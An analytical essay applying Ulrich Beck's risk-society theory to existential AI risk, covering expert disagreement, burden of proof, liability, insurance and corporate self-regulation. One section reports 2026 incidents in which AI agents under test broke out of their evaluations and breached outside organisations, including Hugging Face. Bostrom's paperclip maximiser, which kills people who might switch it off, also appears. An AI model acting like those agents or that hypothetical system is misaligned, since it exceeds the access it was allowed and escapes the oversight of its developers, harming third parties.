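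Treating sceptics as uninformed partly decides who counts as an expert. If people have to master the literature to qualify, and mostly master it because they find it convincing, then the experts will agree that the danger is serious, and their agreement will be weak evidence that it is. The same data would also support the opposite argument, because the most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, and a critic could blame their alarm on that. Field explains this gap by saying that they are concerned with future systems, not existing ones. That is reasonable, but he doesn't interpret the sceptics' lack of knowledge as charitably. Wynne found officials making a similar assumption about the public, but here the people assumed to be ignorant do research on AI.

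A survey that selects participants by their publications on AI risk will have trouble finding sceptics, even if its organisers want to be fair, and the sceptics are partly to blame. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found hardly any scholarly work that systematically sets out the case against existential AI risk. Critics mostly make that case in interviews, blogs and opinion pieces.

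### Sudden takeover and slow collapse

The choice of experts also depends on how people expect the catastrophe to happen. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. The best-known illustration of a decisive catastrophe, which is abrupt, is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It kills everyone because people might switch it off and because their bodies contain material it can use. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from many smaller disruptions, none of which threatens humanity by itself. Together they weaken institutions until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

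Kasirzadeh sets her main example in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, fabricated videos have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments are too distrusted and too busy with trouble at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. A healthier society might have recovered from the same cyberattack after a few very bad weeks.

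Kasirzadeh thinks that decisive risk calls for centralised control, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation agreements. The natural experts would be the people who understand the most advanced models. For accumulative risk, she proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find. That would bring in grid engineers, bank supervisors and election officials, most of whom are probably unfamiliar with AI safety concepts such as instrumental convergence.

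It could also bring in people without credentials. Nobody has experience of a paperclip maximiser, but some of the disruptions in her scenario are already happening on a small scale. A clerk who has lost her work to a machine, or a man who sent money to a fraudster using a cloned voice, knows something about these disruptions from experience, much as the Cumbrian farmers knew about fences.

The definition also affects whose work people take seriously. After leaving Google, Hinton told CNN that his worries differed from those of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms AI does now, because hers were not "existentially serious". On the accumulative view he could be wrong, since a society full of biased and untrustworthy systems might be well on the way to collapse. Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, would exclude this possibility almost by definition, because he takes an existential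 catastrophe to be a single decisive event.

Field's questions about off switches and self-preservation also fit the decisive version better. One of his respondents complained that people expect catastrophe to come from rogue AI when it could come from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". Someone who thinks this could be very frightened and still agree that we can always turn an AI off, an answer Field would count as a sign of the sceptical view.

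The hardest part of accumulative risk to defend is the claim that nobody could recover. Civilisations have collapsed before, and people rebuilt. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing Covid-19 as a local crisis that spread everywhere. But most countries recovered from Covid-19, and the connections that spread the virus also carried vaccines. Her example shows how a disaster could become global, but not why it would be permanent.

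Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects over decades. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is real and is a reason to monitor them. Monitoring is sensible policy, but almost any bad news about AI could count in favour of the theory unless someone says in advance which signs would count against it.

### Who has to prove what

Neither kind of catastrophe can be proved the way chemists proved that mothers' milk contained pesticides. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price argues that people who dismiss existential AI risk for lack of proof have put the burden of proof on the wrong side. He says that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

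Price borrows part of the reasoning from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency room doctors treat many healthy people as possible heart patients, because missing a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. Criminal courts instead let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. In both places, who has to prove what depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

His example of getting this wrong is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986 Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the booster rockets' rubber seals, argued for hours that it was too cold to launch safely. Their managers agreed at first, but gave in after NASA officials said they were appalled and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. The shuttle exploded the next day, killing all seven people on board. In effect the engineers had to prove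 that the seals would fail, when NASA should have had to show that they would hold.

Price then asks how safe AI would have to be. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing the shuttle, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Commercial airlines are far safer, with about one serious accident in ten million flights by his rough count. He suggests the airline rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everyone. The comparison is loose, partly because nobody knows what in AI would correspond to a single flight.

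Price considers two objections. The first is that the engineers had objective probabilities and AI researchers don't. Price replies that the engineers had no large trials to go on either, and that anyone who has to choose must use rough estimates, since doing nothing is also a choice. The second is that anybody could block anything by describing a big enough disaster, a difficulty Beck ran into over nuclear power. Price answers that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny, and that people generally have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm.

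This last answer brings back the problem of who the experts are. Price accepts that there are major figures on both sides and doesn't say who is right. He claims only that those who want to set the danger aside need a much stronger case than those who want to take it seriously. That seems correct, but taking a danger seriously can mean anything from paying for a few studies to banning a technology. A false alarm does little harm in the first case and possibly a great deal in the second, for instance if the ban delays a medicine. By Douglas's reasoning, the more harm a false alarm would do, the stronger the evidence should have to be, so Price's argument supports research and precautions more easily than a ban.

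Suppose a company wants to release a new AI system, and a regulator will accept at most a 1% chance of catastrophe. Five experts estimate the chance at 0.01%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 2% and 5%, and the regulator cannot tell who is right. If critics have to prove harm, the regulator can stop the release only when every expert puts the chance above 1%. Three put it lower, so the company goes ahead. If the company has to prove safety, it has to wait under the same estimates and limit, because it can go ahead only when every expert puts the chance below 1%, and two put it higher.

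Now suppose that someone persuades the regulator to dismiss the two most worried experts as alarmists, or the three least worried as uninformed.

| Experts on the panel | Estimates | Critics must prove harm | Company must prove safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.01% to 5% | Release | No release |
| Without the two most worried | 0.01% to 0.5% | Release | Release |
| Without the three least worried | 2% to 5% | No release | No release |

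No real regulator would demand unanimity, but the example shows why the two sides attack each other's credentials. The least worried expert can block a finding of harm if critics have to prove it, and the most worried can block a finding of safety if the company has to prove that. Averaging doesn't avoid the problem, because the mean of the five estimates is about 1.5%, which is over the limit, and the median is 0.5%, which is under it. Saeri and colleagues report means, and say their experts disagreed most sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were, so a worried minority may have pulled the figures up.

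The decision also depends on the limit a regulator chooses. Price's limit of one in ten million is a thousand times lower than the lowest of the five estimates, so a regulator who adopted it would stop the release under either rule. Saeri and colleagues point out that many official risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and they give dam guidelines as examples. But engineers have seen dams fail and know a good deal about how it happens, so a probability for a dam is rather different from a panel's opinion about AI.

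### Producers who announce the danger

In Beck's theory, the producers of a risk deny that they are doing harm. Some producers of AI, however, helped to raise the alarm about existential risk, which fits the theory worse than anything else in the AI dispute. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed the 2023 statement on extinction. In the same year Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that the world needed a body for AI like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

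Beck saw that the nuclear industry could defend itself by dramatising climate change, so his account allows for producers who emphasise a danger. But climate change comes mainly from coal, oil and gas, whereas an AI company that warns of extinction is warning about its own product, or at least a later version of it. Such a warning defends the company only if the future danger draws attention away from present ones, or if it makes the product look so powerful that investors want a share.

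Critics argue that talk of existential risk serves AI companies' interests. The *Nature* editorial that Price attacks said the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. Swoboda and colleagues cite similar charges from Gebru and the philosopher David Thorstad. Gebru sees talk of extinction as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI. Thorstad says it lets companies appear concerned about safety while doing little about the harm they already cause.

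Swoboda and colleagues turn these complaints into a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not yet exist. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.

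The seven researchers doubt the first premise. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better, and that the rush of investment then made people more afraid. Executives were prominent in the debate, but many academics, politicians and campaigners who do not share their interests also signed the extinction statement. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so the reply is not impartial. It is still a good reply, because Hinton left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, and it is hard to see why he would do that to help the industry sell AI.

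Academics can have their own interests, such as grants, and some depend on funders who care about extinction, but these are not the industry's interests. The reply doesn't settle whether companies profit from a warning that others give in good faith. An executive may sign a statement because it is useful and gain credibility from a professor who signed because she believes it.

The companies disagreed among themselves. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, was among the sceptics and said that the current problems of AI deserved full attention, much as Beck would expect of a producer. Altman, by contrast, warned of extinction. If the same message was good for both their companies, one of the two men misjudged his employer's interests. But the companies' interests may have differed, or both men may have said what they thought. Executives' motives don't show whether the danger is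 real.

Researchers could also measure distraction, though hardly anyone seems to have tried. When Saeri and colleagues asked all 272 experts in the Delphi study which three risks worried them most, 27% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 24% the concentration of power, and 22% each disinformation, the loss of a shared reality, and dangerous capabilities. This suggests that worry about the most dramatic risks had not crowded out everything else, at least among people who study AI risk for a living. Politicians and journalists have less time and may be easier to distract.

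Beck's theory better explains companies that announce danger if we treat denial as only one way to keep control of how a risk is defined. A company that builds a model knows more about it than anyone outside. If it also designs the tests, it can warn about AI in general and still be the one to judge its own product. The 2023 statement did not say that a company should have to prove a system safe before releasing it, so an executive could sign it without taking on any burden of proof. Some companies have since promised extra safeguards for models whose capabilities pass certain limits, but they wrote those limits themselves.

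## Liability and insurance when no one can be held responsible

A company that sets its own safety limits may still have to pay for the damage it causes. The prospect of a lawsuit can make the company careful even when no regulator oversees it, provided that victims can show who harmed them and the company can afford to compensate them. Beck thought modern hazards often prevent both conditions from being met. He called the failure to establish who is responsible "organised irresponsibility", and he took the limits of private insurance as a sign that the damage could exceed what a company can pay.

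### Many causes and no culprit

Beck devoted a chapter of *Gegengifte*, translated as *Ecological Politics in an Age of Risk*, to organised irresponsibility, in which institutions jointly produce a danger and none has to answer for it. Galantino (2022), in *Organised Irresponsibility in the Post-Truth Era*, traces the phrase to the American sociologist C. Wright Mills, who used it in 1951 for a system of power so impersonal that people can't tell who is in charge.

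One of Beck's cases was a lead-crystal factory in the Bavarian town of Altenstadt. Flecks of lead and arsenic fell on the town, leaves turned brown, and residents complained of rashes and headaches. Everyone could see the dust coming out of the chimneys, but three other glassworks in the area gave off the same pollutants, which made it very hard to prove that this one had caused any particular damage. The judge offered to drop the charges in return for a fine of 10,000 marks.

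The standard of proof makes liability hard to assign, as much as the difficulty of tracing pollution does. Suppose four factories emit equal amounts of a poison and a resident falls ill from one factory's share, but nobody can tell which. Each factory has a 25% chance of being the cause, and that chance would fall if more factories emitted the same amount. If a civil court requires proof that a defendant more probably than not caused the illness, it has to find all four not liable, although one of them certainly caused it.

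Courts can change such rules. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California ruled on a suit by a woman with cancer whose mother had taken the drug DES during pregnancy. She couldn't say which company had made the pills. The court allowed her to sue several manufacturers and held that each could owe damages in proportion to its market share. The ruling supports Beck's view that the relations of definition decide who pays, but it also suggests that organised irresponsibility is easier to remedy than he implied.

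Galantino divides responsibility into attributability, which means tracing an action to someone, and accountability, which means making that person answer for the results. Her example is the 2007 accident at the ThyssenKrupp plant in Turin, one of the most serious workplace accidents in Italian history. The trial established serious individual failings, but in her view, blaming particular people excused everyone else who had contributed and left intact the belief that a company can control every technical hazard. She may be right about Turin, but the concept of organised irresponsibility becomes very broad if it covers convictions as well as acquittals.

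### The insurance test

In the 2010 conversation that Culver and colleagues recorded, Beck called insurance the "key answer" to the uncertainties that modernization produces. Nineteenth-century factory owners could say that a worker who hurt his arm must have made a mistake. Accident insurance made such disputes much less heated because the worker could receive money without first proving who was at fault.

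Insurance works well when losses are frequent, limited and independent of one another. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 workshops, each with a 1% chance of a £10,000 fire each year. It should expect about 100 fires and £1 million in claims a year, and if the fires are independent, the total will almost never exceed £1.3 million. If the workshops instead all burn together or not at all, still with a 1% chance each year, the average annual loss is the same, but the insurer owes £100 million in a year when they burn.

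According to Collier, Elliott and Lehtonen (2021), in *Climate change and insurance*, Beck used the limits of insurance cover to mark where the risk society begins. A society crosses that boundary when its technologies outgrow what private insurers will cover. The test is attractive because insurers lose money when they are wrong. An engineer risks little by calling a plant safe, so it is telling if the insurers who would have to pay for an accident refuse to insure the plant.

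Bougen (2009), in *Governing Alongside the Specter of Risk Society*, lists three reasons Beck expected insurers to refuse coverage: effects that spill over borders and generations, probabilities that nobody can calculate, and losses that money can't make good. An insurer might cope with effects that cross borders by limiting a policy to damage within a single country. The third problem is different in kind, because a better calculation would not help.

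### What nuclear operators have to pay

Nuclear power was Beck's favourite example. In 1957 the US Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act, which limited total liability for a nuclear accident to $560 million. Private insurers would cover only $60 million of this, so the government agreed to pay the other $500 million. A study for the US Atomic Energy Commission that year estimated that a very bad accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage, more than twelve times the limit.

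Congress has since moved most of the cost to the industry. Each site carries about $500 million of private insurance, and if that runs out, the operators of all the country's reactors have to contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The Japanese government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion. About 8 trillion yen of that was for dismantling the ruined reactors, which a liability law would not cover because it is not harm to others. The remainder, about $120 billion, is more than seven times the American ceiling.

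Shortly after the Fukushima accident, the Associated Press (2011) pointed out in *Nuclear dilemma adequate insurance too expensive* that drivers from the US to Japan cannot legally drive without sufficient insurance, while governments let more than 440 nuclear plants run with hardly any. It put the possible cost of a catastrophe in the trillions of dollars. Beck (2011) took the accident in *La industria nuclear contra sí misma* as confirmation that nothing and nobody can insure people against such dangers.

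The public pays for the rest. Radetzki and Radetzki, in *Private Arrangements to Cover Large-scale Liabilities*, found that governments in rich countries regularly cover the top layer of damage from industrial catastrophes, openly or by implication, and they call this a subsidy. An industry witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that without a cap and suitable legislation "we wouldn't be in the nuclear industry".

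A liability ceiling also reduces the demand for insurance, so this evidence supports Beck less strongly than it appears to. An operator that can never owe more than its share of $16 billion has no reason to buy cover for $120 billion, so the absence of such a policy doesn't prove that no one would sell it at any price. Heal and Kunreuther leave open whether private insurance markets could manage nuclear risk more efficiently.

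Nuclear law also undermines Beck's idea of organised irresponsibility. The international conventions on nuclear liability hold only the plant's operator responsible, so victims don't have to work out whether a designer, a supplier or a careless technician was at fault. In exchange, the conventions cap the operator's liability. Lawmakers can therefore largely solve the problem of organised irresponsibility without solving that of uninsurability.

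### Insuring what nobody can calculate

Campbell and Currie's charge that Beck misunderstood insurance has some merit here. An insurer may refuse a risk because there is no data yet, because the customer knows more about the risk than the insurer does, or because the possible loss is large compared with the insurer's capital. None of these reasons shows that the technology is especially dangerous or that the risk will stay uninsurable.

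Insurers also accept risks they cannot calculate. Ericson and Doyle's *Uncertain Business*, based on fieldwork in insurance against early death, disability, earthquakes and terrorism, describes how scientific data are often missing or contradictory and how insurers sometimes ignore them. In *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, Ericson and Doyle (2004) conclude that their findings on terrorism cover challenge many of Beck's claims, though they also find the system fragile.

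The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers about $40 billion, under policies that had routinely covered terrorism at no extra charge. Insurers then removed terrorism from their general policies. According to *Terrorism Losses and All* (2012), firms had to buy the cover separately, often struggled to find it at a price they would pay, and sometimes couldn't find it at all. An industry representative told Congress, in terms much like Beck's, that terrorism was an uninsurable event "for all practical and theoretical purposes".

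New Orleans airport had a different experience, which Bougen found in the records of a congressional hearing. Before the attacks, the airport paid $321,000 a year for $300 million of cover against essentially all risks. Its policy after 20 September excluded war and terrorism. A little later, one insurer offered $50 million of terrorism cover for $450,000, and another offered the same amount for just over $300,000. By late October the airport had an offer of another $100 million for $573,000. Together, the two cheaper offers would have cost more than five times as much per dollar of cover as the original policy, and would have covered only war and terrorism.

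Terrorism cover returned within weeks, though on poor terms, and the federal government did not begin to back it until the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Beck conceded in 2009 that private insurers could cover catastrophes, but in his example, as Collier and colleagues report it, they offered terrorism cover only after the state had created a public backstop. The airport's offers show that this is not quite right, because they came before the Act. By 2005 an industry representative admitted that much of the work on terrorism "really is guesswork", and Bougen found that it had become a lucrative line of business.

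In the same concession, Beck expected such cover to be "selective" and "fragile", expanding and collapsing in cycles and relying on government bailouts. This describes what happened better than his original test did, but it makes the failure of insurance a matter of degree and so loses the clear boundary that had made the test attractive.

### What insurers did about AI

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that three large insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from business policies. AIG said it had no current plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, also issued optional wordings that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies starting in January 2026.

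An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. If ten thousand businesses use the same model, the same fault may harm them all on the same day.

Other insurers saw a market, and in 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began backing policies, arranged by the Canadian company Armilla, that pay out when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Insurers did something similar after 2001, when they removed terrorism from ordinary policies and sold cover for it separately. But they excluded terrorism after an enormous loss, whereas they began excluding AI before suffering anything comparable.

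AI developers have had trouble getting enough insurance. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. Anthropic had recently agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, five times the $300 million reported for OpenAI, to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books.

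Under Beck's original test, AI had partly outgrown private insurance by 2026. Insurers were mostly worried about risks such as invented discounts, libel and fraud, so the test doesn't show that AI might destroy humanity. Better data may bring some insurers back, but it is less clear that it would help with the largest risks. Taylor (2008), in *Catastrophes and insurance*, explains how computer models made many extreme risks insurable, but expects the same techniques to fall short for new global threats such as those from biotechnology.

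### Proposals to make someone pay

A court can often find a responsible party when an AI system does ordinary harm. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, misinformed a passenger about a discount for bereaved relatives. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

Cases are harder to prove when the victim cannot see what went wrong inside the system. To address this, the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022. It would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems. If a company had broken a relevant duty of care, courts could in some circumstances have presumed that its fault caused what the AI did, unless the company proved otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the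 proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

Europeans have some remedy under a revised product liability directive, which applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it was not careless, and courts may presume a defect when the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove. But only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so if an AI agent damages a business's computers, the business has to rely on other law.

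In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil argued for strict liability, under which a developer pays for certain harms regardless of how careful it was. He also wants courts to award punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, so that companies pay for the larger danger before a catastrophe happens, while victims can still collect. To set those damages, a court would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, based on testimony from experts who disagree.

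Cristian Trout, in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), proposed that the state act as insurer of last resort. Developers would have to join the scheme and pay fees that reflect the danger they create. Trout would set the fees by surveying experts, including the developers themselves, with a scoring method that rewards honest answers. But honest experts can still disagree widely. The five estimates in the earlier example range from 0.01% to 5%, which would put the fair fee for covering a $1 trillion loss anywhere from $100 million to $50 billion.

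### Why nobody can be compensated for extinction

Compensation requires a surviving victim, someone with money to pay, and a court or insurer to transfer it. Human extinction would remove all three. A permanent loss of control over AI might leave people alive, but if they could no longer correct the system, they could hardly enforce a judgment against its makers. In his 2006 lecture, Beck followed the French philosopher François Ewald in arguing that prevention replaces compensation when a threat to humanity is irreversible.

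Liability loses much of its deterrent effect well before that point. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so the expected cost to its owners is only $1 billion. They therefore have a financial reason to spend up to $1 billion on removing the danger, even though removing it would be worth a hundred times as much to everyone else.

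Beck's test also doesn't work for extinction. An insurer could safely sell a policy against human extinction for almost nothing, because nobody would ever make a claim. The insurers who withdrew from AI in 2025 feared disasters that leave thousands of claimants. We could therefore learn very little about existential AI risk from whether the market for AI insurance booms or collapses. The test works for huge but survivable disasters, such as Fukushima.

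Charging companies in advance avoids part of this problem. A fee like Trout's could discourage a reckless project even if the state could never pay out, though it would then be more a tax on risk than insurance.

### Who answered for the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of the month that Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations in tests going back to April. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September.

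These incidents had the features of organised irresponsibility. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been in contact during the OpenAI test and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The people who might share the blame included those who trained the models, those who designed the tests, and those who were supposed to isolate the agents from the outside world. Hiring a contractor to build or run a test divides responsibility further. Anthropic attributed its breaches to misconfigured evaluations, a description that doesn't identify who configured them.

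Even so, attribution was much easier than in Altenstadt, where there were four chimneys to choose between. All 700 agents belonged to OpenAI, and within days OpenAI had traced the attack to its own test. This counts against the strongest version of Beck's thesis, that modern hazards have so many causes that no culprit can be found. An AI company keeps records of what its systems do, which may make it easier to trace harm to the company than to a polluter, provided the company checks those records and tells others what it finds.

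Accountability was weaker. OpenAI investigated its own agents, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published reports alongside its account on 26 August. Outside reviewers can catch a company's mistakes, but they cannot fine it or order it to pay. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in September, and at the end of that month an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry. Axios reported that the Commission had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the incident can't have prompted the investigation.

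It is less clear who paid. As of early October 2026, no company seems to have announced compensation for the affected organisations, though those organisations may have settled privately or claimed on their own insurance. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work after the incidents, which was a loss to the companies but did not compensate anyone. The damage was apparently small enough for money to make good, so neither incalculability nor the threat of extinction explains why no settlement is visible.

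The disclosures are awkward for Beck, who expected denials. He did allow for exposure, saying in the 2006 lecture that global risk can "tear away the facades of organized irresponsibility". But if both cover-ups and confessions confirm his theory, the incidents cannot test it. It seems fairer to say that the companies behaved better than he would have predicted, at least in the cases that became public.

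The disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic count against Beck only to the extent that the companies were free to stay silent. Hugging Face had already announced the attack when OpenAI identified its own agents as the source, and someone else might eventually have traced them. Anthropic's disclosure is stronger evidence against Beck, though some of the breaches were about three months old by then. In both cases the company knew far more than the people affected and largely chose what to publish. An inquiry with the power to demand the companies' records could establish whether anything is missing from their accounts.

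## Subpolitics: decisions that change society outside parliament

An inquiry can establish what a company did, but only after the company has decided what to build and whether to release it. Beck counted such decisions as subpolitics because companies make them outside parliament. He also used the word for what citizens, judges and journalists do to resist those decisions. In *Politik i det refleksive moderne*, the sociologists Holzer and Sørensen distinguish passive subpolitics, which is social change that arises as a by-product of business or research, from active subpolitics, which is deliberate attempts to change society outside parliament.

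### Progress in place of a vote

Beck argued in *Risk Society* that industrial society had democratised only half of itself. Voters choose a parliament, which debates taxes and pensions, but companies can invest and scientists can do research without a vote on how their work will affect everyone else. People accepted this as long as they equated technical progress with social progress. Beck wrote that "progress replaces voting" and described faith in progress as consent given in advance to goals that nobody has named.

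He thought this arrangement depended on obvious material inequality, which gave governments the clear task of building the welfare state, and on technology that changed slowly enough for politicians to keep up. Both conditions had weakened since the 1970s. People had begun to expect microelectronics and genetics, rather than debates about new laws, to change society. He called research laboratories and the managements of advanced industries "revolutionary cells" disguised as normal workplaces.

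Medicine was one of Beck's main examples. Doctors develop a genetic test or treatment, and parliament considers it only afterwards, partly because its members don't know enough to judge it earlier. The members then have to start from what the profession has already decided. Holzer and Sørensen add that the scientists who mapped human genes were not trying to set a political agenda, but that their work would still change the lives of millions.

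Beck wrote that "politics is responsible for something over which it has no control". Ministers present a development they did not plan as their own achievement, and voters blame them when it goes wrong.

Frontier AI companies fit this account in most respects. A few hundred people decide what a new model will be able to do, and legislators usually find out when it is launched or shortly before. But "passive" describes these companies' intentions poorly. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have published essays on how thoroughly AI will transform work and society, so they can hardly call the transformation a side effect. Beck's point that nobody gave them a mandate for it still applies.

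### Courts, newspapers and petrol stations

Beck thought parliament had also lost power for a happier reason, because citizens had won rights and started to use them. By the mid-1980s, a court case had become almost a normal stage in deciding whether and where West Germany would build a nuclear power station. Experts contradicted one another in court, so the judge had to choose between them. The media had a similar influence. A ministry could ignore an expensive study it had commissioned until television or the magazine *Der Spiegel* reported the findings. Beck also thought decisions were influenced by citizens' groups and by doctors, chemists and physicists who criticised their own professions.

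His later example was Brent Spar, the North Sea storage tank whose remaining oil Greenpeace badly overestimated. Shell planned to sink the floating tank in the deep Atlantic. The British government had approved the plan, and Shell estimated that scrapping the tank on land would cost roughly four times as much. Greenpeace activists occupied it at the end of April 1995, and television crews filmed Shell's efforts to remove them. German motorists began buying petrol elsewhere, and sales at some Shell stations reportedly fell by as much as half. Chancellor Helmut Kohl raised the matter with the British prime minister, John Major. On 20 June, Major defended the plan in the House of Commons, and within hours Shell abandoned it. The tank later became part of a quay in Norway.

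A company and an elected government had agreed on a plan, and motorists who had no vote on it stopped it by buying their petrol elsewhere. According to Holzer and Sørensen, Beck saw the outline of a global public in this boycott and in the protests against French nuclear tests in the Pacific. He thought civil society would discover its power through a series of such successes. But he also regarded these campaigns as symbols of a bad conscience (the motorists kept driving), and he worried about how much they depended on media images.

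The boycotters had no mandate either. Nobody had elected Greenpeace, and there was no procedure for correcting it when it got the figures wrong. But it published its worst estimate only a few days before Shell gave in, when the boycott was already well under way.

Boycotts can matter even when few people join them. Holzer and Sørensen cite Danish surveys from the 1990s in which about 30% of consumers counted as political consumers, who chose or avoided goods with the wider community in mind. They suggest that ethical investment funds frighten large companies more through the publicity they attract when they move money than through the money itself.

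Brent Spar is a discouraging model for anyone worried about existential AI risk. Shell could satisfy its critics by scrapping one tank, which cost little compared with its German petrol sales. An AI company would have to give up most of its business to satisfy people who think its technology may kill everyone, and a customer who leaves one frontier AI company will probably go to another. A boycott seems more promising against a particular product or contract.

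### Three possible futures

Beck ended *Risk Society* by describing three possible futures, which he thought could overlap. He called the most likely one "back to industrial society". In it, governments treat each new hazard as a problem that technology will solve, and as a market for more technology. Their motto is "the same as ever, only bigger, faster, and more". High unemployment makes this future more likely, because a government that needs jobs will not turn investors away. But a government that has promised to leave industry alone can do little when the forests start dying. Beck cited West Germany's long dispute over catalytic converters and motorway speed limits. He feared that voters who watched their governments fail in this way would eventually turn against democracy and ask for a "strong hand".

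In the second future, democratised technology, parliament would discuss a technology's consequences before companies and laboratories took the basic decisions. Reformers had proposed "modernization parliaments", where experts from several disciplines would examine and approve plans. Others wanted something like a welfare state for the environment, with powerful agencies and an insurance scheme for people harmed by pollution, who would no longer carry the whole burden of proof. Beck shared the aim but expected a lot of bureaucracy and too much deference to scientists. He also thought the reformers wrongly assumed that modern society has a control centre that parliament could take over.

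Beck preferred what he called differential politics, which would leave power scattered and protect the people who criticise it from inside. Courts and newspapers would need to be strong and independent, but he did not think they would be enough, because people often need technical training to see a hazard at all. Outsiders could judge what was being prepared in the laboratory "only when medicine opposes medicine" and nuclear physics opposes nuclear physics. He therefore wanted people to have a right to criticise their own profession or employer, which they would have to fight for as they had fought for the right to strike. Parliament would set the legal conditions, protect rights and help the parties reach agreement.

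Beck left out nearly all the detail, and admitted that the forums where experts would argue in public were "a completely unwritten page". A more basic problem is that when an engineer with a protected right to speak calls a model unsafe, the board can still release it. Her right makes a difference only if a judge, a minister or a customer can act on what she says. California's SB-53, an AI law passed in 2025, takes a small step in Beck's direction by protecting employees of frontier AI companies who report catastrophic risks.

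### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for its own conduct. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research institute, the original policy defined capability levels and the precautions each would require. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the precautions in place before a model reached the next level.

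On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released a new version without that commitment. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which relays a report in *TIME*, attributes the decision to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the company's board, who approved it unanimously. Anthropic now promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, but no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses, and quotes a board member who did not want the company "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

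Anthropic's stated reasons mostly concerned its competitors and the government. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a policy passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited a shift in American policy towards competitiveness and growth. None of these reasons is evidence that the models had become less dangerous than Anthropic had feared in 2023.

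The argument about competitors is still serious. Suppose three companies are each about to reach the same dangerous capability, a few months apart. If the most careful one stops, the world gets the capability almost as soon from the two less careful ones. But if all three companies reason this way, none of them stops. The argument also relies on each company's opinion of how careful it is.

Beck distrusted appeals to necessity. He thought outside pressures dictate what people do only if "we allow them and make them dominate". Competition constrains Anthropic, but Anthropic is also one of the companies its rivals are racing against.

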